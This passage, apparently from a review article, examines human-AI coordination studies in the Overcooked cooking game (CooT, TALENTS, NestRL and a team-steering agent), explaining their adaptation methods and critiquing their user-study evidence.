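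CooT also kept some habits despite having a record of earlier episodes. Three players noticed that it would not add an onion to a pot that already held one or two. The obvious workaround is for the player to finish those pots, as with a frozen agent.

The paper reports people's average scores over all eight episodes, but not how the scores changed between episodes. The three frozen agents could have been a useful comparison, since people had just as much time to learn their habits. If scores had risen faster with CooT than with the frozen agents, that would have been some evidence that CooT's adjustment helped people, though some frozen agents may be harder to learn.

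### TALENTS and guessing a strategy during play

TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, adjusts to its partner within an episode. The researchers trained a generative model on games between artificial players and grouped the styles it had learned into strategies. They then trained the agent with partners generated from each group, telling it which group each partner came from.

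With a person, the agent has to infer the group. It gives each one a weight, starting with equal weights. At every step, each group's model assigns a probability to the action that the person actually takes. The program updates the weights in two steps:

1. It multiplies each group's weight by that probability raised to the power η, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It replaces each weight w with (1 − α)w + α/K, where K is the number of groups and α is a small number.

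The agent then plays the response it has learned for the group with the largest weight. The second step, called fixed share, keeps every weight from falling close to zero. Suppose there are two groups, "fills pots" and "serves", with η = 1 and α = 0.01. A person fills pots for a while and then starts serving, and each serving action is three times as likely under "serves". If the weight of "serves" had dropped to one in a million, it would take 13 serving actions for it to overtake the weight of "fills pots". Fixed share keeps it above 0.005, so five actions are enough.

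The researchers tested this by swapping the artificial partner halfway through an episode. A version of the agent without fixed share did not identify the new partner and scored lower in the second half.

In the user study, 119 people each played one four-minute game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent trained directly on a population of partners. Each person played in one of three layouts. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than those with either other agent. People also rated TALENTS higher than the population-trained agent for fluency and trust, but not significantly higher than GAMMA.

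The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the degrees of freedom in the tests, the analysis of scores included about 86 people and the analysis of ratings about 64, so the ratings come from only about half of the participants.

The same people played with all three agents, so differences in the players' skill do not explain TALENTS's lead. But the agents also differed in their training, and the researchers tested the version without fixed share only with artificial partners. The study therefore shows that TALENTS was a better partner, but not that adjusting during the game made it better. Comparing the first minute with the last would have helped to test this, especially if people had also played with a version of TALENTS that could not change its first guess.

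### NestRL and partners that adapt back

CooT and TALENTS, like HSP, trained with partners that did not learn. If such an agent treats a person as fixed, each adjustment it makes can prompt the person to adjust too, and the two may never settle on a plan. *NestRL*, the 2026 study by Biswas and colleagues, tries to prepare an agent for a partner who is also adjusting.

Letting two learning agents train together is the obvious approach, but they tend to develop private signals. In the researchers' tests, agents trained this way succeeded in every episode with their training partner and in only 18.75 per cent with a stranger. Biswas and colleagues instead trained the agents in levels:

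- **Level 0** consists of hand-written players that each stick to one recipe.
- **Level 1** agents learn to adapt to the level 0 players.
- **Level 2** is the final agent, which learns with frozen copies of the level 1 agents.

A level 1 agent still reacts to its partner after its parameters are frozen. The final agent therefore practises with partners that adapt to it, without the two inventing signals together.

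The kitchen offers three recipes, and the players have to agree on one. Level 1 agents mostly learned to wait for their partner to choose. This works with a partner that has already decided, but two players who both wait get nothing done. The final agent learned to go first. It committed to a recipe before its level 1 partner in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and in 84 per cent of those episodes the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe.

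The final agent succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes with new level 1 partners, compared with 63 per cent for the same design trained only with level 0 players. The test favoured the final agent because its practice partners had learned in the same way as the test partners.

It is less certain that leading caused the improvement. Success was not significantly higher when the final agent committed first (88.7 per cent against 83.1 per cent). However, that comparison leaves out episodes where the players never put a recipe on the plate, and so excludes many of the deadlocks that leading is supposed to prevent.

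In the user study described earlier, the delivery rate rose significantly faster over a round with NestRL than with PACE (p = .008). The 25 participants also rated NestRL more adaptive (4.42 versus 2.56) and felt less rushed with it (4.92 versus 6.64).

Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent's adaptation. General practice is an unlikely explanation, because the same people played with both agents in a counterbalanced order. But an agent that goes first is also easier to follow, and people may have become quicker at recognising its choice and joining in. In that case, people would be doing much of the learning, even though the agent received the high rating for adaptiveness.

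### Leading the team towards a stronger plan

An agent can also use what it infers about the team to change what the person does. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) call their version "team steering". They trained a pool of teams, giving agents extra reward for actions that made a teammate more likely to do something useful next. They then trained a program to recognise which of these teams the current play most resembled.

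If p(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Q = Σ p(m)S(m).

During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose two teams score 0.9 and 0.4. If the play's resemblance to the better team rises from 20 to 60 per cent, Q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the bonus is based on the 0.2 increase. The agent isn't penalized when Q falls, so in principle it could earn extra by letting play get worse and then improving it again, but the ordinary reward for soup discourages this.

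In the human study, 10 people each played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent. Everyone played one game with each of three agents in each of three layouts. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so people could stop and think about what the agent was doing without losing game time.

The steering agent did best in Pipeline, a layout where players must pass ingredients along a chain. Teams with one person averaged 251.4 points with it, compared with 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. The lead over MEP is worth about one soup. The p-value against GAMMA is the smallest the test can give with ten people, so all ten scored higher with the steering agent. In Forced Coordination, teams with two people scored significantly higher with the steering agent than with either of the others, but the differences in the other layouts were not significant.

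The agent's parameters did not change during the study, and each person played with it only once per layout, so the study tests adjustment within an episode. It cannot show whether the agent steered people towards a better plan or fitted in with the plan they already had. Researchers could test this by comparing people's movements in games with this agent and with another agent, and checking whether this agent made their movements more like those of the stronger teams in the pool.

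Steering may require the person to adjust more. Sheng and Paleja warn that it could encourage efficient patterns that some people do not want. They asked players in a questionnaire whether they often had to adjust their own actions, and whether the agent was reliable and predictable. However, the paper reports only averages over broader categories such as fluency and trust, so it doesn't show how players answered these individual questions.

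### Telling two learners apart

None of these studies separates the agent's learning from the person's, but resetting the agent's memory after several episodes could. Suppose a person and an agent score 40 points in their first episode and 80 in their tenth. The researchers then secretly clear the agent's memory and have the person play another episode. If the score falls to 60, the person's learning accounts for about 20 of the 40 points gained. The other 20 depended on what the agent had stored, including any plan that works only when both remember it.

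A second group should play every episode with an agent whose memory the researchers clear between episodes. Comparing the groups would show how much people learn when the agent does not, and whether they learn different things. A person whose agent gradually learns to move out of their way may never discover the workaround that people in the second group find.

The 20-episode study by McDonald and Gonzalez resembles that second group because its agent never learned between episodes. Running an equivalent study with CooT in the same kitchen would be a practical place to start.

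### Predictable or adaptive

Learning an agent's habits is more useful when the agent is predictable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), which concerns AI systems that give advice, argues that people learn over many interactions what a system does well, and that updates should stay compatible with what they have learned. An Overcooked agent that changes after every episode is, in effect, updated each time. In Paleja and colleagues' demonstration, the player who copied a frozen agent's clockwise routine could rely on it because the routine never changed.

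In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a simulated robot that adapted to its partner performed worse the more often the partner changed behaviour. A player who tries a new workaround in every episode may be similarly hard for an agent to adapt to.

However, there is little evidence that people benefit much from predictability in Overcooked. In the studies described earlier, showing players a frozen agent's rules did not measurably raise scores, and showing them its settings hardly raised enjoyment.

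Adaptive agents have had better results so far. CooT, TALENTS and NestRL all outscored the agents they were compared with, and people tended to rate them higher. But the researchers were again testing their own agents. The longest run with one agent was also only eight short episodes, which left people little time to benefit from learning a frozen agent's habits.

An agent that adjusts to the player is probably the better choice for a single short meeting, but it is unclear whether this holds for a longer partnership, where how the agent adjusts may matter more than whether it does. An agent could adjust during the first few episodes and then keep to what it has learned, which would give the player a stable routine to plan around. It could also keep its route fixed and adapt only its choice of jobs, so the player would not have to relearn which way to walk.
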